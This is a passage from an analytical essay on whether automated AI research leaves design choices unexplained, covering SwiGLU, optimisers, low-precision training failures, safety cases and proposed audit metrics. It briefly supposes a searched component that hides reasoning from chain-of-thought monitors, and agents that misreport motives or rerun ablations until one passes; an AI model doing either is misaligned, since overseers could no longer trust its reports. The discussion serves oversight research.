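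Which design is better can also depend on what the comparison holds equal. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared the optimisers Muon and AdamW on small models. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs of runs. With equal training time, Muon still did better on images, but AdamW did better on language, because Muon's optimiser steps took up more than half of the training time. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW on NVIDIA's models with billions of parameters. These results are compatible, since the share of training time that Muon's steps take depends on the size of the model, the batch size and the code. But an engineer who is told only that Muon is better can't tell whether that applies to the next model.

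Human researchers have therefore set a precedent for using designs that nobody understands, provided that somebody has compared them fairly with the alternatives. Researchers have also sometimes gone a long time without making such comparisons.

### What a human team keeps

Even when a team writes nothing down, its members remember some of their reasons. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the most important product of programmers' work is their "theory" of the program, meaning the understanding that lets them explain and justify each part and see how to fit a change into the existing structure.

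His main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A wrote one, and group B set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. Group B had the annotated code, long design documents and personal advice from group A, but in several major proposals it ignored facilities discussed at length in the documents and instead added patches that would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Members of group A saw this at once and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

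Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documents alone is "strictly impossible", but his example shows only that one set of documents was not enough for one team. Lion is a counterexample for short designs, since mathematicians built a theory of it that nobody had when the search produced it.

Surveys at Microsoft support Naur's more modest point that much of the understanding stays in people's heads. In *Software Development at Microsoft Observed* (Venolia, DeLine and LaToza, 2005), 66% of developers reported trouble understanding the rationale behind a piece of code, more than reported any other problem. *Maintaining mental models* (LaToza, Venolia and DeLine, 2006) found that developers recovered such knowledge by exploring the code and interrupting their teammates, and then kept it only in memory. The gaps that Sun and colleagues found in written records therefore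 exaggerate how much human teams have lost, because teammates could probably have supplied some of the missing reasons, whereas after an automated search there may be nobody to ask.

An agent can answer questions, though. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues in *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building* that agents visibly build theories in their logs by forming, testing and revising hypotheses about a program. But they start from nothing in every session. Saved logs help, but a new agent reading them is in group B's position, and its answers need the same checks as any account an agent gives of a design.

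The person supervising the agents can also hold the theory. Goedecke rejects about 80% of his agents' output at a glance because it doesn't fit his understanding of the system, and he ends up using about 10%. This works only if the person can keep up with the agents. The two agents in Li's dashcam study averaged nearly 390 experiments a day, and spending five minutes on each of a day's experiments would take 32 hours.

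Human teams also have fewer choices to justify. Shazeer's paper covers one component, while an automated search may settle hundreds of details in one run. Gencoglu and colleagues warned in 2019 that automated methods were becoming so complicated, and came with so few ablations, that it was hard to tell which parts of a solution mattered. But an automated system can run ablations that a human team would never have time for, as some of the agents in Prime Intellect's speedrun did. It may leave more or less comparative evidence than people do, depending largely on whether its operators ask for it.

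### Is passing the tests enough?

Medicine offers a well-known precedent for relying on tests without an explanation. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and patients benefited from it long before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain and inflammation.

Paul Dix, quoted in Willison (2026), similarly argues that AI can keep refining complex software "until it just works", given a good verification system and proper direction. His example is a million lines of code that an AI system wrote and then refined over a couple of months, and which now run on millions of developers' machines. The AI was translating a program from one language to another, so the developers could use the old program as an "oracle" to check the new one.

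An oracle makes this argument much stronger because it gives the right answer for any input. Most machine learning designs have nothing like it. Their evaluator scores them on a chosen set of examples under a chosen training protocol, and the evaluator itself may be faulty.

Tests also cover only the conditions that somebody tried. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its developers switched an 8-billion-parameter language model to 8-bit numbers late in its training. This made training 26% faster and raised the loss by only about 0.01. Training stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, so a trial of 200 billion would have found no problem, but then the loss rose so much that the developers switched back. In separate work, they made 8-bit training more stable by moving the normalisation steps, which reduced the number of extreme values inside the network. An engineer who knows about such values can monitor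 them before the loss starts to rise.

But an explanation doesn't remove the need for tests. In the early 1980s, researchers linked aspirin in children with flu or chickenpox to Reye's syndrome, a rare disease that damages the brain and liver. Vane had explained the drug's benefits a decade earlier, but his explanation had not predicted this harm.

### Failure when conditions change

The best evidence that missing reasons can cause problems comes from SwiGLU itself. If xW and xV both equal a large number z, Swish leaves z almost unchanged and the output is about z², so a z of 100 gives about 10,000. Such large outputs are a problem when training uses 8-bit numbers, which can take at most 256 different values. The training program has to scale its numbers to fit a narrow range, and one huge value can push the ordinary ones so close to zero that they become hard to tell apart.

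*Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) describes how researchers traced extreme values in language models first to SwiGLU, and later to gated units in general and to normalisation placed before each layer. *PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the consequences in training at Ant Group. A model with SwiGLU trained stably with 16-bit numbers, but with 8-bit numbers its loss spiked, mostly after 76,200 steps.

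Shazeer's experiments could not have revealed this, because they did not use 8-bit training. But the formula alone shows that the output grows with the square of the input, so anyone who had checked how the function behaves for large values could have predicted trouble at low precision years before it appeared.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar failure when they tested a larger model. HybridNorm, one of the two modifications that passed their strict test at 1.2 billion parameters, normalises values after each feed-forward part instead of before it. At 3 billion parameters, training with HybridNorm broke down on all three seeds, between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The pattern matched a weakness of normalising after a layer that other researchers had described in 2020. Anyone who knew that work had a reason to test a larger model before relying on HybridNorm.

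The evidence for this risk is fairly strong, because it includes controlled comparisons in which a successful design failed after one condition changed. However, people designed both SwiGLU and HybridNorm, so these examples don't show that automated designs fail more often. Both failures were also easy to notice, and the main loss was computing time.

### Parts that nobody dares remove

If nobody knows why a component is there, removing it is risky, so engineers may leave it in and build around it. In the nearest documented example, Naur's compiler, additions accumulated for ten years until the original design no longer worked as intended. This is weak evidence, because it is a single anecdote about human programmers and Naur does not report that anyone was afraid to remove the additions.

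This should be less of a problem in machine learning, because an engineer or an agent can delete a component, retrain and check the score. But retraining a large model for every doubtful component takes too much compute, and tests on smaller models are only a partial substitute. Zhao and colleagues retested seven promising modifications at 3 billion parameters, and all seven still beat the baseline. But they ranked quite differently than at the smaller size, with a rank correlation of −0.27 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). Tests on a small model could show that these components helped, but not which were most worth keeping in a larger one.

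### Side effects that the score misses

A design can score well and still damage something that the evaluator doesn't measure. In ordinary attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier words add up to one. Sigmoid attention drops this requirement and weights each word independently. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, its loss on held-out text was only 2.4% higher than the baseline's, but its accuracy on the 12 tests fell from 48.3% to 32.2%. Another modification, SSMax, raised the loss by 3.0% and lowered accuracy by six percentage points. A search that scored designs by loss alone would have ranked both close to the baseline.

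Zhao and colleagues found this gap only in changes to how attention produces its output. By contrast, a failed change to the residual connections raised the loss by 13%, a clear sign of the drop in accuracy.

The result concerns ability, so it supports the worry about safety only by analogy. Safety properties include whether a model refuses dangerous requests and whether its written reasoning lets a monitor see what it is doing. If a search found a layer that let a model do more of its reasoning internally and write less of it down, the model's score could rise while the monitor became less useful. Researchers could settle the matter by training models with and without a component found by search and testing both for safety as well as accuracy. Until they do this for many components, nobody can say how common such side effects are.

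Adding safety tests to the evaluator would help, but only with properties that somebody thought to measure. Knowing how a design works can suggest other properties to test. For example, an engineer who knows that a component saves computation by shortening the written reasoning has an obvious reason to check its effect on monitoring.

### Weaker safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a model handles 10,000 independent test requests without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is

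(1 − p)^10,000,

which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The test is therefore good evidence that the model fails on fewer than 3 requests in 10,000. At a million requests a day, that still allows up to 300 failures a day, and the calculation holds only if the test requests resemble real ones.

Understanding how a design works can sometimes make it possible to extend a safety case to conditions that nobody tested. Jiang and colleagues designed PowLU, a replacement for SwiGLU, to grow more slowly at large values, and showed mathematically that its growth is close to linear for very large inputs, including those that no experiment covered. This doesn't prove that training will be stable, but it removes one known cause of failure. By contrast, Thompson's evolved circuit worked less well even on another part of the same chip, so a safety case for it would have to cover each copy separately.

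The statistical limit on testing is certain, but it is unclear how much an unexplained design adds to the difficulty. Even if engineers could justify every part of a language model's architecture, its behaviour would still depend on billions of trained weights that nobody chose individually. Most of the uncertainty in a safety case may come from those weights. Unexplained design choices probably matter more when an architecture or training method is itself meant to make the model safe, for example by making its reasoning easier to monitor.

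### Less knowledge for the next design

PowLU also shows how an explanation can lead to a better design. Jiang and colleagues knew that SwiGLU's rapid growth was the problem, so they looked for a function that would behave similarly for small inputs but grow more slowly for large ones. With their usual setting, an input of 10 gives about 53 with PowLU and 100 with SwiGLU, while an input of 100 gives about 350 with PowLU and 10,000 with SwiGLU. PowLU scored about as well as SwiGLU on standard tests and made 8-bit training more stable. The researchers compared stability by swapping the functions partway through training, so this test doesn't show how a model would behave using PowLU with 8-bit numbers from the start.

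In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) favour developing AI scientists but warn that people may produce papers without understanding them. If AI reduces the incentive to gain expertise, people could gradually lose the knowledge needed for deeper advances. They also expect research groups that consult the same models to converge on the same methods. They argue for these concerns but present no data on whether any of this has happened.

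Other evidence suggests that designers can make progress without a justification. Developers used SwiGLU in successful language models for years without an agreed explanation of why it works. Comparing designs can also guide later work when the mechanism is unknown. Wen and colleagues found that the fastest optimisers all multiply gradients by matrices instead of rescaling each number separately, so designers know where to look even if they don't know why this works. Automated research could find many more such patterns, provided it keeps its failed designs as well as its successful ones.

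### What nobody has justified and what nobody could

A design without a justification may simply be one that nobody has studied for long enough. Six years after Shazeer's paper, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, proposed a mechanism for gated units. It concerns the condition number κ, which is the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how training on one example affects the others. Training makes fast progress in some directions and slow progress in others, and κ measures how uneven the progress is. In the worst case, the loss after t steps is at most

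(1 − 1/κ)^t × the initial loss.

This bound takes about 4,600 steps to fall to 1% of the initial loss when κ is 1,000, and about 460 when κ is 100.

Lyu and colleagues proved that a gate lowers κ in a simplified two-layer network with very wide layers and random inputs. For n training examples with d input values each, κ grows in proportion to n/d without a gate and n/d² with one. In experiments on larger networks, including GPT-2, gates barely changed the gap between training and test error, so the benefit seems to come mainly from faster training. This is a plausible explanation of why SwiGLU works, though the proof doesn't cover deep language models. The main mathematical tools date from 2010 and 2018, so the delay doesn't show that gated units were impossible to explain.

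The account also covers only part of what an engineer might want to know, because a good explanation of why a design works may not explain its failures. Faster training is a reason to use a gate, but it doesn't predict trouble with 8-bit numbers, which comes from how the function behaves at large values.

In other cases the reason cannot be recovered, for example because nobody recorded it, or it never existed, as with many of the operations in a DARTS cell. An engineer who establishes that the alternatives work equally well can stop looking for a reason and pick whichever uses the fewest resources.

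The hardest case would be a design whose real advantage depends on so many small interactions that no explanation short enough for a person to follow could predict its behaviour. Such designs may exist, but failing to explain a design doesn't prove that it is one of them. DiscoRL, for example, has been only partly analysed so far.

When nobody can justify a design, an engineer can still compare it with its alternatives, although not every choice is worth testing. An engineer who has a hundred unexplained choices but can test only ten could start with those whose failure would do the most harm and those that a planned change in scale, number format or hardware is most likely to affect.

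## How well does the history of architecture search predict automated AI research?

An engineer who can test ten out of a hundred unexplained choices is in a tolerable position. With ten thousand unexplained choices, ten tests would hardly help. The history of NAS suggests that automated research could produce lists of that length. This forecast rests on four premises:

1. AI systems will do much of the design work in AI research.
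2. The process will not keep sound reasons for its designs.
3. Nobody will recover the reasons as fast as new designs appear.
4. Developers will use the designs anyway.

Each premise can hold in only a fraction of cases, and these fractions multiply. Suppose AI systems make half of all new design choices, 60% of those choices lack sound reasons, nobody recovers the reasons for 70% of these, and developers use 90% of the choices that remain unexplained. Then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 19%, of all new choices are automated, unexplained and in use. These numbers are invented, but they show that every premise can hold in at least half of cases while the problem affects only a minority of designs.

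The forecast also needs a comparison with human researchers, who leave many designs unexplained. Automated research makes the problem worse only if it leaves a larger share of designs unexplained or produces far more of them.

### How much of the design work AI does

AI agents now do a large part of the research work at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the published figures mostly concern coding and running experiments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure counts running time, including that of agents started by other agents, and comes to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. Time spent on failed ideas therefore counts as much as time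 spent on successful ones.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August it had grown, as had technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI says that people set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

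A count of output doesn't measure design very well, though. An agent that writes a training script may choose the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights and the order of the data without being asked to. These design choices are counted as code, and choosing between two architectures may take only a single line.

In November the company published a second report under the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish tasks without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They managed 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of the work of writing code that runs and serves finished models. Researchers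 presumably delegate the tasks they expect agents to handle, so these figures don't mean that agents do 46% of research. Engineers also wouldn't usually call monitoring or serving model design.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company's internal data for eleven weeks, and most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9. Alternative analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

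Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it also includes METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI.

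Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the 80%. The argument uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, up to a constant.

Suppose AI makes research labour four times as productive and the company quadruples its research compute to keep up. Progress is then four times as fast, with labour contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Dividing the credit in proportion to the exponents gives AI 55% of METR's 80%, or 44%, so Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. But the company would have less reason to buy the extra compute if its agents had nothing to run on it, so how much credit AI gets is partly a matter of definition.

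Neither estimate gives the share of design work done by AI. The best public clue comes from METR's interviews. One researcher, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), said that people used to skip some experiments because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. This suggests that people still choose most of the larger design ideas, while agents build and test them and make an unknown number of smaller choices. The first premise is already true of implementation, and the trend in the task figures suggests that it will become true of more of the design work.

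Neural architecture search (NAS) doesn't help us assess this premise, because its programs never took over much of the work. They chose the design of cells or the sizes of layers, while people decided nearly everything else.

### Where agents differ from NAS programs

The other premises depend on how closely today's agents resemble the older search programs. The last column of the table shows how each difference is likely to affect whether the reasons for a design get lost.

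| Feature | NAS programs | Research agents in 2026 | Loss of reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the search space | People, who listed the options | Largely the agent, within a goal and a test that people set | More likely |
| Prior knowledge | None beyond the options | Much of the published literature | Less likely |
| Cost of a trial | Hours or days for a small network | Minutes for a small model, weeks for a very large one | Less likely for small models, more likely for large ones |
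| Written reasons | None | Plans, notes and reports | Less likely, if somebody checks them |
| Ablations and proofs | Left to people | Agents can attempt both | Less likely |
| Commercial pressure | Moderate, and many results were public | Strong, with much of the evidence secret | More likely |

In neural architecture search, people defined the search space, and anyone who wanted to know their reasons could read earlier papers or ask somebody. When an agent can rewrite any line of the training code, nobody defines the options in advance. The language model's training makes some programs far more likely than others, but nobody has documented why.

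Prior knowledge has the opposite effect. Agents have mostly combined published techniques, and a published technique often comes with tests and a proposed mechanism. Checking whether these apply to the new system is easier for an engineer than starting with nothing. This advantage would shrink if agents moved to unfamiliar methods. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) mentions novel mathematics as one reason people might find the results of automated research harder to understand.

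The compute each trial takes matters because ablations need many trials. Removing k changes one at a time and training with s seeds takes (k + 1) × s runs, including the runs of the complete design. For 20 changes and five seeds, that is 105 runs. In Karpathy's autoresearch project, where a run lasts five minutes, one GPU could finish them in under nine hours. A company that needs a month and thousands of GPUs to train its largest model won't repeat the training 105 times, so it has to rely on smaller models, whose results don't always carry over to the largest one.

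Agents can also work on proofs, which no NAS program could do. The mathematical analysis of Lion took some guesswork. An agent could try many guesses, and software can check a proof written in a formal language. But a theorem covers only the system it describes, which for a large language model is usually a simplified version of the model, as in the work on gated units.

Four of the six differences therefore favour agents, at least in part. But commercial pressure could outweigh several of the others, because a company decides whether its agents run ablations and who may see the results.

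### Whether the process keeps its reasons

Chan and colleagues argue that AI systems could make research easier to audit. Agents produce logs, written reasoning and records of their internal activity, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. People rarely leave such complete records, so the second premise looks weak on this point.

NAS programs could also have left complete records, but researchers often didn't save or publish them, as Li and Talwalkar's audit showed. An agent's logs can likewise be deleted, lost to software errors or kept secret, and most of the configurations in Li's dashcam study were not fully readable. NAS is probably a good guide here, because the availability of records depends more on the habits of the people running the system than on the kind of system.

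Even complete logs would contain only some of the reasons. They can show what an agent tried, but the agent's stated motives may be inaccurate, and it may never have run a fair comparison. The second premise therefore holds better for comparative evidence and mechanisms than for the record of choice.

Agents may also change what people remember. OpenAI reports that attendance at several teams' office hours for researchers with technical problems fell in 2026, and that one team stopped holding them. Traffic in a main internal support channel also fell. OpenAI treats this as progress because agents are good at troubleshooting. But answering colleagues' questions has also let developers pass on reasons that nobody wrote down, and they have fewer occasions to do this when researchers ask an agent instead. The exchange with the agent does leave a text that others can search, though. Nobody has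 measured which effect is larger.

### Whether explanation can keep pace

AI agents could explain more designs than people have, because their labour is cheap. An agent can run ablations overnight, search old papers for a mechanism and write down a prediction for another agent to test. It can do this even for dull components that no researcher would spend a week on. It can also start the day a search ends, whereas work on explaining the DARTS cells started years later.

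This optimistic forecast can be right even if the number of unexplained designs grows. For example, a team might adopt 20 design changes a month and explain five of them. The table compares this with a case where agents speed up both adopting and explaining changes.

| | Adopted per month | Explained | Unexplained | Share unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 20 | 5 | 15 | 75% |
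| Design 8 times as fast, explanation 2 times | 160 | 10 | 150 | 94% |
| Both 8 times as fast | 160 | 40 | 120 | 75% |
| Design 8 times as fast, explanation 20 times | 160 | 100 | 60 | 38% |

In the last row, the team explains 20 times as many designs as before, and the unexplained share has halved, but four times as many unexplained designs arrive each month. An engineer who inherits one randomly chosen component is less likely than before automation to get an unexplained one. However, someone responsible for the whole system has more unexplained components to deal with, and more possible interactions among them.

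An eightfold increase is plausible for code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the period from 2021 to 2024. Kwa stresses that this isn't eight times as much research, and many lines of code involve no design choice. But if the company's total review time stayed the same, each line would get an eighth as much attention.

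Human checking limits how far explanation can speed up. Suppose explaining a design takes 40 hours, with 36 spent running tests and writing up the results and four spent by a person checking that the explanation makes sense. If agents take over the 36 hours, each person can still explain only ten times as many designs. That would just match the tenfold speed-up in research labour at Anthropic that Cotra infers, very tentatively, from METR's assessment. Another agent could do the checking too, but people would then have to trust that agent and its tests. The explanation would still be available to anyone who asked for it, and an explanation that has correctly predicted new results is useful even if nobody has read it.

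Compute also limits how much extra labour can speed up research. In the model that Tadepalli uses, ten times as much labour with the same research compute makes progress about 3.5 times (10^0.55) as fast. If explaining designs takes labour and compute in the same proportions as finding them, extra labour alone won't help explanation catch up. Explanations that depend on reading and mathematics would gain more from it, and those that depend on ablations of large models would gain less.

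Experiments that explain a design also compete for GPUs with experiments that look for the next one. OpenAI's September report gives an idea of how quickly a lab can reassign research compute. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2%, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. Labs are unlikely to use spare compute for explanations unless somebody reserves it for them.

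The third premise is the least certain of the four because it depends on how companies divide labour and compute between finding designs and explaining them, which they don't publish.

### Whether developers will wait for reasons

The fourth premise has more evidence behind it. Developers have repeatedly used designs without waiting for an explanation, as they did with SwiGLU and Lion.

Developers have a strong reason to compare a change with the existing design before they adopt it, because a bad change can ruin an expensive training run. OpenAI says its researchers design improvements, build the means to test them at scale, and put only the winning ideas into a core training run. Such tests provide comparative evidence, though perhaps only for several changes together. Developers will probably keep using designs whose mechanism is unknown, as they always have. Using designs that nobody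 has compared with an alternative is riskier for large models, but may be common for the small choices that agents make while writing code.

Companies sometimes pause work when they see a danger. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training on its latest models after an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That attack was an obvious failure, but an unexplained component in a model that scores well gives nobody a comparable reason to stop.

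### The limits of a single precedent

Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and ask how often the outcome in question occurred. NAS is a natural case to include when forecasting automated AI research, but it is only one case.

Suppose a forecaster has no idea how often the reasons behind automated designs are lost and treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The forecaster then counts NAS as one case in which the reasons were lost. The expected rate is now (1 + 1) / (1 + 2), or about 67%, but the 95% probability range for the true rate runs from 16% to 99%, so one precedent is compatible with almost any forecast.

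The many NAS papers don't count as separate cases, because several of the best-known studies used the DARTS search space, CIFAR-10 and similar training code, so the same flaw could affect all of them. Whether NAS belongs among the cases where reasons were lost is also debatable, since there was never a reason to prefer many of the operations in a DARTS cell over the alternatives. Choosing NAS as a precedent because its results were hard to repeat also means selecting the case by its outcome.

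Other reference classes lead to different forecasts. Searches over short programs produced Lion and the FunSearch programs, which people could read and at least partly explain within months. Research agents also write readable code, so they may belong in this class. Another possible class is human-designed changes to the transformer. Most didn't help when other researchers tested them, and even the successful ones could go years without a good explanation. Agents that recombine published techniques under commercial pressure have much in common with the people who made those changes.

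The NAS record is most useful for predicting problems that didn't depend on what kind of program did the search. Weak baselines, noisy scores and reports of only the best run would mislead anyone, and simple baselines have since matched elaborate code-evolution systems too. The record is much less useful for predicting what happens when the designer can read the literature and run an ablation on request.

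### What companies could measure

Measurements of current research would be better evidence than any precedent. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for the automation of AI research, and they count understanding the research process as part of oversight. Some of the metrics track the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight the research needs and what it gets. None directly measures whether anyone can justify a design, but several could be extended to do so.

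| Indicator | How to measure it | Related metric from Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tested changes | Share of adopted changes that somebody has removed and retested with several seeds | Share of AI-generated outputs that have defects |
| Passed ablations | Share of adopted changes whose removal lowered the score by more than the noise | The same |
| Independent replication | Share of adopted changes for which a separate team or agent found the same benefit without seeing the first result | The same |
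| Successful predictions | Share of stated mechanisms that correctly predicted a new experiment | None |
| Delay | Median time from adopting a change to testing an explanation of it | None |
| Time spent understanding | Hours that people spend working out why changes help | How researchers divide their time |
| Unreviewed changes | Share of changes that agents adopt without human approval | Lists of what AI systems may do without approval |

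The first two indicators should be reported separately. Suppose a company adopts 100 changes, tests 40 of them, and finds that 28 help. The share with a passed ablation is 28%. Of the other 72 changes, 60 have never been tested and 12 showed no clear benefit in the full design, so the company may be able to remove those 12 and stop looking for a reason for them. A company that tested all 100 and found the same 28 useful changes would have the same pass rate but would know much more about its system.

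Somebody other than the agent should randomly select which changes to audit. METR observed in an earlier note that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes, and an agent that needs a passed ablation may keep testing until it gets one. A random sample of 50 changes would estimate a true share of 60% to within about 14 percentage points, which is precise enough to reveal a large decline but not a small one. The audit should also include changes that people made. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether automation had made anything worse.

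Asking researchers whether they understand their systems would be easier but less reliable. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR concluded that a staff survey on AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. People are also likely to overestimate their understanding of a design after reading a fluent explanation of it.

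An experiment could test understanding more directly. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours of working time to speed up a training script with the help of one of two Anthropic models, chosen at random. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6. Researchers could also ask participants at the end to predict how much slower the script would run without each of their changes, then check by removing the changes one at a time. If people with the newer model worked faster but predicted worse, that would show that their faster work came with less understanding.

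Some of this would be easy to start. Chan and colleagues count researchers' time and permission lists among the most feasible metrics, while studies of defects in finished work take the most effort. OpenAI's November report already has a section on how its researchers allocate their time. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it was for METR's assessment, since the percentage of changes with a passed ablation reveals little about what the changes were. Chan and colleagues also suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals.

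If the pessimistic forecast is right, the share of changes that are tested will fall and explanations will take longer to appear as agents take over more of the design work. If cheap AI labour instead makes explanation easier, the tested share should rise, starting with small models, where an ablation takes minutes.
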